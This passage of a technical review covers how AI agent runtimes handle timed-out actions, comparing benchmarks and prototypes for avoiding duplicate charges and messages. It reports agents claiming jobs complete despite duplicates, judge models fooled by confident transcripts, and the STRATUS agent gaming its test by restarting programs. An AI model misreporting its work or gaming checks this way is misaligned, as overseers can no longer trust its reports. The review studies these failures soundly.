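| A saved intention and proof that sending never began | Drops the intention and releases the permission |
| A saved intention, and sending may have begun | Records the outcome as unknown, uses up the permission and does not resend |

Zhang's rule for the last case is "reopen is not redispatch". A timeout or a dead process never counts as evidence that nothing happened. The outcome stays unknown unless the developer has installed a way to query the service, such as a receipt lookup. If the call belongs to a supervised task, the task stops and is marked as needing an operator's attention.

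Restoring a checkpoint in Agent libOS keeps the history of outside effects, including the charge, and does not restore revoked permissions. When the runtime starts a copy of the agent from a checkpoint, it also removes single-use permissions. The bookkeeper's approval could not return in the way described above.

This approach makes more work for people. If the runtime crashes just before the request leaves the machine, no charge is made, but somebody may still have to check. Where a service accepts idempotency keys, resending the saved request would often settle the matter sooner, but Zhang uses keys only to help find out what happened. Zhang does not claim an exactly-once guarantee. Agent libOS passed all 33 of its main test tasks, but these tests show that the software follows its own rules and don't measure how often people would have to step in.

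*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, a similar runtime that keeps a timed-out action in an "uncertain" state until a separate query settles it. The query may also return "still uncertain", which is the right answer when a charge could still go through late. On a set of command-line tasks, an agent with Praxa's added planning, checking and recovery features passed 17 of 36 trials, as many as the agent without them, and used 37% more input text. The trials measured task completion, so they give little indication of how many duplicate payments recording uncertain outcomes this way would prevent.

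## Experiments on how models act when an outcome is unknown

When a charge times out, a runtime often passes the error to the model, which decides what to do next. In 2026, several researchers tested how well models make this decision, and their results differed widely. After a lost reply, the best models in one test created a duplicate in 0.5% of cases, while agents in another did so in more than half. Most of that gap comes from whether the model or the software beneath it decided to repeat the request.

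### Six services and a hidden ledger

Li's benchmark, Limbo, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agent gets a routine job, such as billing two or three customers and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once.

In a run with a fault, Limbo applies one of twelve faults to one of the agent's calls. Some leave the outcome unknown, such as a timeout, a misleading server error, or a batch that stops halfway. Another is redelivery, where the agent sees only a normal confirmation. The rest are plain refusals, such as a rate limit. A ledger hidden from the agent records every effect, and a program, not a model, grades the run against it.

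Only two of the services' eleven non-idempotent operations accept an idempotency key. The billing service's list of charges is always up to date, but the sent-mail folder can lag by two minutes, and one social platform has no list of posts. An agent that is unsure can look things up, wait on a simulated clock, or ask an on-call operator, who knows the true outcome and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent reports the job's status and lists any operations whose outcome it is not certain about.

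Li ran 25,930 episodes, each one attempt at one job. They covered nine models, a minimal runtime and three production runtimes (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The runtime made little difference when the models and faults were the same, with all four runtimes producing duplicates in 26% to 30% of episodes.

### When a lookup can settle the question

Li classes six of the models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the service had carried out a request but the network lost the reply, these six nearly always checked whether the request had taken effect before acting again, and they created a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, created duplicates in 18%.

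Models created duplicates more often when the error was misleading. When the service did the work but returned code 500, the frontier models created duplicates in 8% of episodes and the weaker ones in 47%. In one of Li's examples, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, got a 500, and immediately sent the email again, although the first had already gone out.

The frontier models got these results while still retrying when necessary. When the first request had never run, agents completed the job in 99% of episodes and created duplicates in 0.6%. They also had no way to guess whether a timed-out request had taken effect. Li compared pairs of episodes that differed only in that, and the agent's first action was the same in 87% of pairs. Across two runs of the same situation, the first action matched in 82% of cases, so the hidden difference had no visible influence.

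*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) used the same kind of matched pair in a test built from 81 software engineering templates. According to Li's summary, five models blindly repeated the action about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to query the action's status. The frontier models in Limbo did much better, but nearly every service there offers a lookup. Models may check when they can and guess otherwise, which would explain both results, though the two tests also used different models and tasks.

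### When the original request is still on its way

Checking whether a request took effect before retrying it does not work if the request has not finished. In Limbo's standard late-commit scenario, the request times out but still takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The six frontier models created duplicates in 56% of these episodes.

In one job, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn and another platform. When the LinkedIn request timed out, the agent listed the recent posts there, published the announcement again, opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the job as completed. The original post then appeared, 90 seconds after the first request. GPT-6 Astra, given the same job and fault, asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement went out once.

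GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate of late-commit duplicates among the six models, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 72%. Retrying too quickly was not the main problem, since Li found that all 123 episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request ended in a duplicate. In nearly all of these episodes, the agent had waited only for the documented lag of a list. Only 1% of the 84 episodes in which the agent never repeated the request had a duplicate.

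Redelivery produced duplicates in 74% of episodes with frontier models and 75% of those with weaker models. These rates probably just reflect how many of the tested operations were not idempotent and had no idempotency key.

### A lookup that misses pending work

Agents did better on the platform with no list of posts, even though they could not check anything there, than on the platforms with one. Leaving redelivery aside, when a request had taken effect or was about to, frontier models created duplicates in 13% of episodes with no lookup, 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with a lagging one.

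The frontier agents asked the operator in 87% of these episodes when they had no lookup available. When they did have one, they used it and treated an empty list as proof that the request had never run.

This is partly because of how Li built the operator, who sees the true state of every failed request and answers long after a 90-second delay has passed. A real on-call engineer may have only the same misleading list. Also, only one platform lacked a lookup. I would not conclude that services should remove their lists. The important feature is a lookup's ability to report that a request is still pending.

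*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tests a lookup that can report that an outcome is still unknown. The agent handles an order whose payment is pending and must decide whether to ship the goods, refund the customer, charge again or wait. Four business systems show copies of the facts that may be late or wrong. A separate status query returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed. In 86 episodes each, three Gemini models used this query 99.6% of the time, and they shipped or refunded before the payment had settled or failed in 0.4% of episodes.

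The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made exactly the right decision in 93.0% of episodes, as did a hand-written rule that waits for the status query before doing anything irreversible. The model's mistakes cost an average of $13.99 per order, compared with $6.30 for the rule. Some orders had no good option because the payment settled only after the customer's deadline.

Sharma told the models in their instructions that a pending payment has no outcome yet, while Limbo's agents had to work this out themselves. All three models also came from one company. Still, the contrast with Limbo suggests that models handle an explicit "unknown" much better than an empty list.

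A safety layer can mislead a model in the same way as a bad lookup. Li built a guard, a software layer between the model and the services, that checks for the effect before it lets an identical request through. The guard also adds a note to the error explaining that it will make this check. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol did worse on late commits. The model asked the operator in 3% of these episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then repeated the request in 88%, up from 59%. The guard's lookup could not detect pending requests either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

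The same guard did help the weakest model in that comparison, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which did the job exactly once in 76% of episodes with the guard and 59% without it. Li recommends that such a guard attach keys silently, or state that the outcome is uncertain without offering to resolve it.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the service

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates each factor explains, by fitting a statistical model and averaging each factor's contribution over the orders in which the factors could be added. For faults that a lookup can settle, the choice of AI model accounts for 53% of the explained variation and the service's contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounts for 81% and the AI model for 8%.

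These percentages depend on what Li chose to vary. The experiment with production runtimes used only frontier models, which differed less from each other, so the AI model's share on the faults a lookup can settle fell to 39%. Li also added this split between faults later, having planned to analyse them all together. The result is still plausible because it matches what Li had proved about late commits.

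In a more direct test, Li changed only the contract, running four of the models again with services that accepted a key on every operation that was not already idempotent. The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes, although no software forced them to, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys on every write |
| --- | --- | --- |
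| Executed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Executed, server error | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

The figures in the first column are higher than the frontier rates because one of the four models was weaker. After a late commit, agents repeated the request with its original key 432 times, and none created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created duplicates. When the guard attached the keys, agents did the job exactly once in 99% of episodes.

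Improvements on the agent's side can't match that without keys. Li tested a hypothetical runtime that could detect every pending request and block any repeat of one that was going to succeed. With the original services it reached only 87%, and almost all of its remaining duplicates came from redelivery.

### Waiting compared with keys

Li also measured the downside of waiting, by having the runtime hold back a repeated request until a set time had passed and then check. Late requests all took 90 seconds in one version of the test and between 40 seconds and two hours in the other. The table gives the share of late-commit episodes in which the agent did the job exactly once.

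| Policy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average length of an episode with varying delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Runtime waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Runtime waits 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Runtime waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Runtime waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
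| Agent decides, with keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

If the firm knows that its payment service never takes more than two minutes, waiting is the better choice here, even over keys, because agents sometimes forget to send a key. When delays are long and unpredictable, waiting an hour still leaves more duplicates than using keys. Li invented the range of delays, so the 84% is weak evidence about any real service.

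### Retries that the model never sees

Many client libraries retry failed requests before the model receives an error. Li also tested software that did this up to three times per request. Agents then did the job exactly once in 50% of episodes, down from 72% when they decided for themselves whether to retry. Every time a reply to an unprotected operation was lost, the retry duplicated the operation, and the model received only the final success.

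Using a better model barely reduced duplicates. They occurred in 49% of episodes with each of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 52% with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The automatic retries also made episodes shorter and cheaper, which may be why people don't notice the problem in ordinary use.

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran most of their main study under similar conditions. They gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, twelve business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or replacing a running cloud service. They paired each run that had a fault with a fault-free run using the same random seed, so they could distinguish a failure to recover from a failure to do the job at all.

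In experiments by Sah and colleagues, agents succeeded in 83.54% of runs without faults. The researchers then examined the counterparts of those successful runs, in which the service carried out the request but the network lost the reply, and 46.72% of these succeeded. When the runtime repeated any failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials had duplicate effects.

These averages reflect differences between the workflows more than differences between the models. The models could complete eleven of the twelve workflows when no fault occurred. With naive retries, three of the eleven recovered every time and five never did. For instance, repeating the step that creates a release tag is harmless because Git does not allow the same tag to be created twice, but the customer database renewed a service agreement again when that step was repeated. Adding keys raised recovery only from 42.77% to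 53.49%, a difference that was not statistically significant, because only three of the twelve services checked them.

Sah and colleagues later repeated the test with two larger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which did no better. With naive retries, recovery was about 21% for Gemini and 22% for GLM. When the researchers made all twelve services honour keys, recovery rose to 97.24% with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model's provider returned an invalid reply before the agent had called any tool.

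Gemini 3.8 Flash appears in both benchmarks, which helps to reconcile their results. When it made its own decisions in Limbo, it created duplicates in 14% of episodes with a lost reply, a misleading error or a partial batch. Under naive retries in UndoBench, the figure was 66%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the same direction as in Li's own test of automatic retries.

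In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, duplicates were common because the baseline prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. They tested one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. At the highest fault level, the agent following this prompt produced duplicates in 72% of runs of a task that ends with a welcome message. A wrapper that checked before retrying and added keys cut this to 20%, and all 25 of its runs completed the task.

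| Test | What decides whether to repeat | Models | Duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, reply lost | The model | Six frontier models | 0.5% |
| Li, reply lost | The model | Two weaker models | 18% |
| Li, mixed faults | Automatic retries | Four models | 49–52% |
| Sah and colleagues, reply lost | Automatic retries | Two small Llama models | 53% |
| Sah and colleagues, reply lost | Automatic retries | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% |
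| Mansoor and colleagues, highest fault level | A prompt that requires retries | Gemini Flash-Lite | 72–76% |

Sah and colleagues' main study has another weakness as a test of judgement. The first request had always succeeded, so an agent that never repeated a request would have looked perfect. One of their methods checked for the effect where it could and didn't retry where it couldn't, and it recovered every run whose twin had succeeded. A firm that adopted "never retry" on this evidence would leave invoices unpaid whenever a request really had been lost. Li and Sun avoid the problem by pairing each case of a lost reply with one that looks identical but in which the request never ran.

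### Before, during and after the change

Sah and colleagues varied the timing of the fault in later experiments with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. When the fault occurred before the service had changed anything, naive retries recovered 78.44% of runs, with no duplicates in the runs whose twins had succeeded. When it occurred after the change but before the reply, naive retries recovered 21.48%.

Faults in the middle of a change were the hardest to recover from. On the four workflows that could stop halfway, naive retries and keys for individual calls recovered no runs. A key stops the same call from running twice, but it does not finish a job that spans several steps. Checking before retrying recovered 25.89% of runs, all of them in one cloud workflow. The lookup showed that the new version of the service was already in place, so the runtime skipped that step and switched the traffic over.

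In the Git workflow, the interrupted operation left behind a lock file that made later attempts fail. Even if the runtime had detected the file, it could not have recovered, because it had no way to remove it. Recovering from a half-finished change requires a suitable repair action as well as an accurate lookup of the current state.

### Small changes in wording

Limbo's agents were explicitly told to do everything exactly once, and most real instructions don't include this requirement. Li removed it and ran six of the models again. On faults that a lookup could settle, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Late-commit duplicates rose from 58% to 71%. So the frontier rates above are probably a little optimistic for everyday use.

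*AGIBenchmark* (2026) also suggests that agents check less often outside Limbo, where frontier agents nearly always checked after a timeout. In 310 episodes where an agent received an ambiguous reply, it successfully looked up the state first in 63, successfully repeated a related action first in 12, and did neither in 235. The count records only the order of the agent's calls, so in some of those 235 episodes the agent may have had good reason to move on.

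Documentation also affects the rate of duplicates, which rose from 22% to 34% when Li deleted every statement about how quickly lists update. Adding a warning that an operation was not idempotent did not reduce duplicates (24%), perhaps because the models already treated it that way. Agents were not clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. They repeated irreversible actions, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

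Liu and colleagues found a stranger sensitivity. They gave a model one decision to make after a timeout, along with the original key and a full explanation of why repeating the request with that key was safe. In some prompts they added a second, wrong key and varied only its description. An agent could easily meet a stray key like this in a log or an example. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, out of 40 decisions each, were:

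| Description of the wrong key | Safe retry with the right key | Retry with the wrong key | No retry, outcome left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No wrong key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The word "recovery" may have made the wrong key look like the one to use. That would explain the 11 unsafe retries, but not why the model so often didn't retry when it had good reason to. Other phrasings produced a similar pattern. The model made 27 safe retries out of 120 with descriptions like "possible recovery key" and 113 out of 120 with neutral ones.

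Two larger models from the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the right key all 40 times under every description, so the problem may be limited to smaller models. Liu and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off. If the runtime attaches the key itself, the model doesn't have to choose one.

The order of the options also affected how often models chose to retry. When the prompt offered no key and said little about how reliable the lookup was, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was listed first.

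A model can also look much safer in a single decision than over a whole task. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol treated the outcome as unknown in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 calls, it created duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The settings differed in many ways, but an agent that declines to retry at one step can still retry later.

### From test rates to real rates

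The researchers chose how often each fault occurred, and the percentages depend heavily on that mix, so they are not estimates of how often a firm's agent will charge customers twice.

Suppose 100 requests time out, of which 50 never ran, 45 ran but lost their replies, and 5 are still in progress. At Limbo's rates for careful agents, this would produce about three duplicates, nearly all from the 5 requests still in progress. If 50 never ran, 30 lost their replies, and 20 were still in progress, there would be about twelve duplicates. Either figure could be closer to the truth, because nobody has published how often the timeouts agents encounter are followed by a late commit.

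Limbo and UndoBench also inject only one fault per run. In a real outage, the lookup may time out along with the charge, and the on-call operator may have many other alerts to handle. Mansoor and colleagues did allow several faults in one run. In a small separate test, they found that an agent that checked but never retried completed 80% of tasks, with duplicates in 20%. An agent that checked and then retried completed 72%, with duplicates in 28%, since each retry could run into a new fault. The difference is too small to settle which approach is better.

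The simulated jobs are also short. Limbo's longest job has about ten writes, so these tests cannot measure how often an agent forgets, after hours of work, that it has already sent a request.

### False reports of completion

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced a duplicate. The agent reported the job as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% of them it also listed no operation as uncertain.

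Most of the duplicates came from two faults, redeliveries and late commits. After a redelivery, the agent has seen one request and one confirmation, so its report honestly reflects what it knows. After a late commit, the agent has seen a timeout, so it could have listed the original request as uncertain.

Agents also report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined failed runs from simulated customer service. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of the failures ended with a false claim of success. In telecom tasks, where both the customer and the agent could operate the system, only 3% did.

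Having another model read the transcript is not a reliable remedy. The same study tested five AI judges with five kinds of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave higher marks to transcripts with confident endings, regardless of the tool results. A simple program that counted words scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before.

Neither method could find a redelivered charge, because the transcript looks the same as if the customer had paid once. Li suggests that runtimes show users which outcomes are uncertain. That would help after a timeout but not after a redelivery, when the runtime would have no uncertain outcome to show. The bookkeeper would find the second $200 charge only in the payment service's own records.

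## Prototype runtimes tested with injected faults

A runtime can handle recovery in ordinary code instead of leaving it to the model. Researchers have built several prototypes that do this and tested them by deliberately making tool calls fail. The prototypes use widely different methods, but all of them need someone to supply information about their tools that they cannot determine automatically, and the results depend heavily on whether that information is correct.

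### Who writes the compensations

SagaLLM, a prototype that Chang and Geng published in 2025, applies sagas to agents and has a language model prepare the recovery in advance. As Perera and colleagues describe it, a model turns the task into a plan, which a person checks. A model then writes the program that carries out the plan, chooses a compensation for each step and identifies the inputs it needs. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, SagaLLM makes a new plan.

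Perera and colleagues' own prototype, RAC, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and works out the recovery afterwards from a log.

1. Before each tool call, RAC adds a record to the log and marks it "pending".
2. If the call succeeds, RAC saves the result and marks the record "completed".
3. If the call fails, RAC marks it "failed". If the error looks temporary, RAC repeats the call, pausing between attempts.
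4. If the repeats fail, RAC asks a model for another tool that could do the same job.
5. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for everything the agent has done, starting with the steps that depend on earlier ones.
6. RAC adds a report of all this to the model's context, and the model decides what to do next.

In the trip example, the log already lists a flight and a hotel booking when the car booking fails. RAC takes the hotel's confirmation number from the saved result, cancels the room, and then cancels the flight the same way.

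To do this, RAC needs a record of which tool undoes which, and where to find the undo tool's inputs. The developer can supply both in the agent's code. The tool's maker can name the undo tool in the Model Context Protocol description, in a new field, `x-compensation-tool`. Otherwise RAC uses a model to find the pairs. Most of the tests used a model for this, and on the tasks where Perera and colleagues also tried hand-written pairs, both versions succeeded every time. However, the test tools came with matching undo tools, which many real services don't offer.

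The third step is risky when an outcome is unknown. If the hotel's reply is lost, RAC would probably class the timeout as temporary and book a second room. The published algorithm doesn't check for the first booking or attach an idempotency key. If the retries also fail and RAC rolls back, it won't have the first room's confirmation number, which was in the lost reply.

RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless operations, such as printing text to the screen, have no opposite, and raising an error each time would disrupt normal use. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would cancel the flight and the hotel and report a successful rollback while the employee still had a message confirming the trip.

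RAC's published rollback procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails, logging the error and informing the user but skipping the remaining steps. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, the firm is left with both bookings, even though the airline would have refunded the flight.

### How RAC compared with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues tested both prototypes, along with ordinary LangGraph agents, on customer-service tasks and harder planning problems. They report that on complex problems RAC was 1.5 to 8 or more times better in both running time and use of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The advantage varied widely between tasks.

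| Task | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling jobs on machines that stop temporarily | 1 of 3 runs succeeded, 71,000 tokens, 532 seconds | 3 of 3, 9,000 tokens, 18 seconds |
| The same with machines that stop for good | 2 of 3, 80,000 tokens, 202 seconds | 3 of 3, 76,000 tokens, 58 seconds |
| Booking three flights when the third always fails | 1 of 3, 95,000 tokens, 173 seconds | 2 of 3, 189,000 tokens, 74 seconds |
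| Telecom support | 100% succeeded, 100,000 tokens, 32 seconds | 99%, 176,000 tokens, 58 seconds |

RAC fully completed 99% of the telecom tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, but RAC was slower and used more tokens. An agent could also succeed without fully completing a task if it handed the customer to a person and left no side effects behind.

SagaLLM's repeated planning explains much of its token use on the other problems. In one extra test without limits, on the problem where machines stop permanently, it went through ten rounds of planning and used five million tokens before giving up.

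The comparison has two weaknesses. Perera and colleagues could not get the published SagaLLM code to work and received no reply from its authors, so they repaired it themselves. They also ran each planning problem only three times. Even with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, no system both cancelled the first two flights and left a clean record in any of three runs of the hardest case.

The problems that Perera and colleagues added also involve failures the agent can see, such as the failed third flight booking. None of them includes a booking that went through but returned no reply, the case in which retrying first, as RAC does, could do the most harm.

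### Holding effects until earlier work is finished

Atomix, the prototype by Mohammadi and colleagues, compensates for reversible calls and, unlike RAC, also holds back irreversible ones. The difficult part is deciding when to release them, especially when several agents work on the same records.

Atomix groups related calls into a transaction and opens the gate only after two events. First, the orchestrator, which schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction once every call in it has returned or ended. Nothing can be added after that, and if a tool produces another effect anyway, Atomix aborts the transaction.

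The second event concerns other transactions. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a trip or a customer's order. The orchestrator raises a resource's frontier to *e* only when every transaction with a number below *e* that touches the resource has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction *T* with number *e*(*T*) may commit only if

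frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

Because the frontier depends only on transactions with lower numbers, a transaction never has to wait for itself.

Suppose one agent moves the employee to a different hotel in transaction 7, while another emails the itinerary in transaction 8. Atomix also gives the trip a version number, which goes up with every committed change.

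| Event | Frontier for the trip | Version of the trip | What happens to the email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction 8 reads the trip, queues the email and seals | 7 | 3 | It waits, because 7 is less than 8 |
| Transaction 7 commits the new hotel | 7 | 4 | It still waits |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 8 | 4 | Atomix checks whether transaction 8 is up to date |
| Atomix finds that transaction 8 read version 3 | 8 | 4 | Atomix discards it, and the agent starts again from version 4 |

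Without these checks, the employee would receive the name of the old hotel. Locking the trip during each call wouldn't help, because the second agent would release the lock after reading and then spend several seconds writing the email. In a simulation where four agents competed over the same orders, per-call locks allowed an average of 4.9 conflicting changes per run, and Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

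### Atomix under faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated customer service for an online shop. Each tool call had a set chance of failing, chosen to stress the methods rather than match any real service. The faults included lost acknowledgements, redelivery, timeouts and failed compensations. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed its task and left no duplicates or unresolved side effects.

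When 30% of calls failed, Atomix succeeded cleanly in 17 of 30 runs (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs it again, succeeded in 16 (53%), while six other methods succeeded in between 0% and 7% of runs. Without any faults, Atomix succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, so most of its failures in the fault tests probably came from the model.

The gap between Atomix and the other methods depended on the tasks and on how the faults arrived. Mohammadi and colleagues also used WebArena, where agents operate websites, and OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer. In another test on the shop tasks, faults came in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%.

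| Method | Shop, 30% faults | WebArena, 30% faults | OSWorld, 30% faults | Shop, bursts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomix | 57% | 57% | 37% | 67% |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 53% | 37% | 57% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 48% | 32% | 50% |
| Saga compensation | 7% | 10% | 4% | 43% |
| No transaction layer | 0% | 3% | 0% | 60% |

The last column, where faults came in bursts, is the closest to a real outage. In that test, an agent with no transaction layer succeeded almost as often as one with Atomix. When faults came independently at 10%, nearly the same average rate, the success rates were 27% without a transaction layer and 73% with Atomix. Bursts leave more runs with few or no faults, so good recovery has less chance to raise the success rate. A firm whose services fail in occasional outages may therefore gain much less from Atomix than the first column suggests.

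Atomix helped most when acknowledgements were lost. When this was the only fault, affecting 10% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 63% of runs, compared with 43% for saga compensation and 30% with no transaction layer. When redelivery was the only fault, Atomix had no advantage: it succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 70% for saga compensation and 73% with no transaction layer. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the alternatives themselves to isolate one mechanism at a time, so these figures don't measure any commercial product's performance.

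### Messages that should never have gone out

Checkpoint replay looks much worse when the agent has to send a message that can't be recalled. Mohammadi and colleagues set up a workflow that ended in an email or a similar message, then introduced one of five reasons to abandon it: a failed tool, a rejected alternative plan, outdated information, a veto just before the commit, or a timeout. They ran 100 trials for each reason.

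| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No transaction layer | 500 |
| Atomix with the message labelled as reversible | 300 |

In a matching test where the message was valid, every method sent all 500 messages, so Atomix's zero did not come from blocking every message.

For each reason that workflows failed, a method sent either every invalid message or none, so the other figures are not probabilities. Saga compensation failed for four of the five reasons because it learned of the workflow's failure only after sending the message. Checkpoint replay failed after tool errors and timeouts because rerunning the workflow sent the message again. For a firm whose workflows usually fail for one reason, the result for that reason is the relevant figure, not the total.

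Two other methods also sent no invalid messages after Mohammadi and colleagues wrote special code for the email tool. The researchers estimate that such code takes 30 to 50 lines per tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix.

If the reply is lost after Atomix releases an email, the outcome can still be unknown. Atomix can suppress repeats that pass through its own record of keys, but the prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that effects happen exactly once when a distributed system crashes. Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In a test, it committed all 22 requests that broke a business rule, and it rejected them only after the researchers added a separate check.

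### Undoing repairs that make things worse

Compensation and gating both depend on the runtime correctly detecting whether a task has failed. An agent trying to repair a broken website may get a success message for every command and still leave the site in a worse state. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human involvement and measures the state of the service before and after each attempt.

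They define the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that express how much each matters. If the whole system is down, *μ* is infinite.

A repair attempt may contain up to 20 commands. STRATUS measures severity before and after running them. It keeps the changes if severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them all, starting with the most recent. A repair can therefore raise severity temporarily. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent moves work off a faulty machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program, severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

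Chen and colleagues use this rule to prove that severity after any completed attempt is never higher than when the agent found the fault. An attempt that stands has not raised severity, and if STRATUS undoes an attempt, severity returns to its value before that attempt, so a series of attempts cannot raise it either.

The proof relies on an undo that restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS is designed to ensure this by rejecting or replacing commands it cannot reverse. If the agent tries to delete a file, for instance, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. The cloud platform, Kubernetes, also helps in a way that a payment service does not, because it accepts descriptions of a desired state, such as "run three copies of this program". Undoing a change mostly means sending the old description again, which is harmless to repeat if a reply gets lost.

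The undo made a large difference in tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 13 simulated faults.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, each starting from what the last one left behind | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with an undo after each failure | 9 of 13 |

The best existing agent repaired six faults. STRATUS took almost four times as long as that agent and cost $0.88 per fault, compared with $0.21, mainly because it kept retrying. The numbers are small, but the middle row suggests that retrying helps little when the agent has to work around damage from its earlier attempts.

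STRATUS repaired nine of a second set of 18 faults. Chen and colleagues report that in eight of the 18 problems, it exploited a flaw in the test by restarting the affected program, which made the injected fault disappear. Restarting would not fix a wrong setting or a broken machine, so this result is weak evidence of how well STRATUS would handle real repairs.

The guarantee is also narrower than "never makes things worse". Other agents see severity only before and after an attempt, but customers use the website throughout. When severity rises to 30 before the undo, some customers may fail to place an order, and nothing restores those orders. The proof also assumes that only the agent changes the system, while a real fault can spread on its own. Severity covers only what somebody has chosen to monitor, so a repair that lost customer data without setting off an alert would pass the test.

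*AOI* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution, and proposes separate components for observing, testing and acting. That criticism seems only partly fair, since STRATUS also forbids its detection and diagnosis agents to change anything. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety rules that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, and cites only STRATUS in support.

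*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the model's own confidence to check data analysis, since many tasks have no health score. The agent works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result, and only validated cycles enter its permanent workspace. During validation, the runtime compares the probability the model assigns to its code with and without the evidence it has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the model probably didn't use it, and the agent tries again. This works for files and tables, which the agent can discard. For outside effects such as a card charge, the design falls back on keys and compensations.

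### Acting only if every possible state allows it

Zhu and colleagues built a runtime that, unlike these designs, explicitly tracks what may have happened to a request that timed out. It keeps a list of all the states that fit the evidence, updates the list after every action, and blocks any action that would do harm in even one of those states.

Let *B*ₜ be the set of possible states at step *t*. The runtime takes action *a* and observes *o*. Its model of the service gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*), and the observation to expect, obs(*s*, *a*), for each state *s*. The new set is

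*B*ₜ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B*ₜ and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }.

The runtime works out what it would have observed in each possible state, removes the states that don't match what it did observe, and moves the rest forward in time.

Suppose the firm's $200 charge times out. The runtime can rely on late charges always going through 90 seconds after the timeout and on the payment list being up to date. It cannot use an idempotency key. It starts with three possible states and reads the list after 15 seconds.

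| Possible state | Starting weight | What the list would show at 15 seconds | Weight after an empty list | Total charges if the agent retries now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The charge never ran | 50% | Nothing | 91% | 1 |
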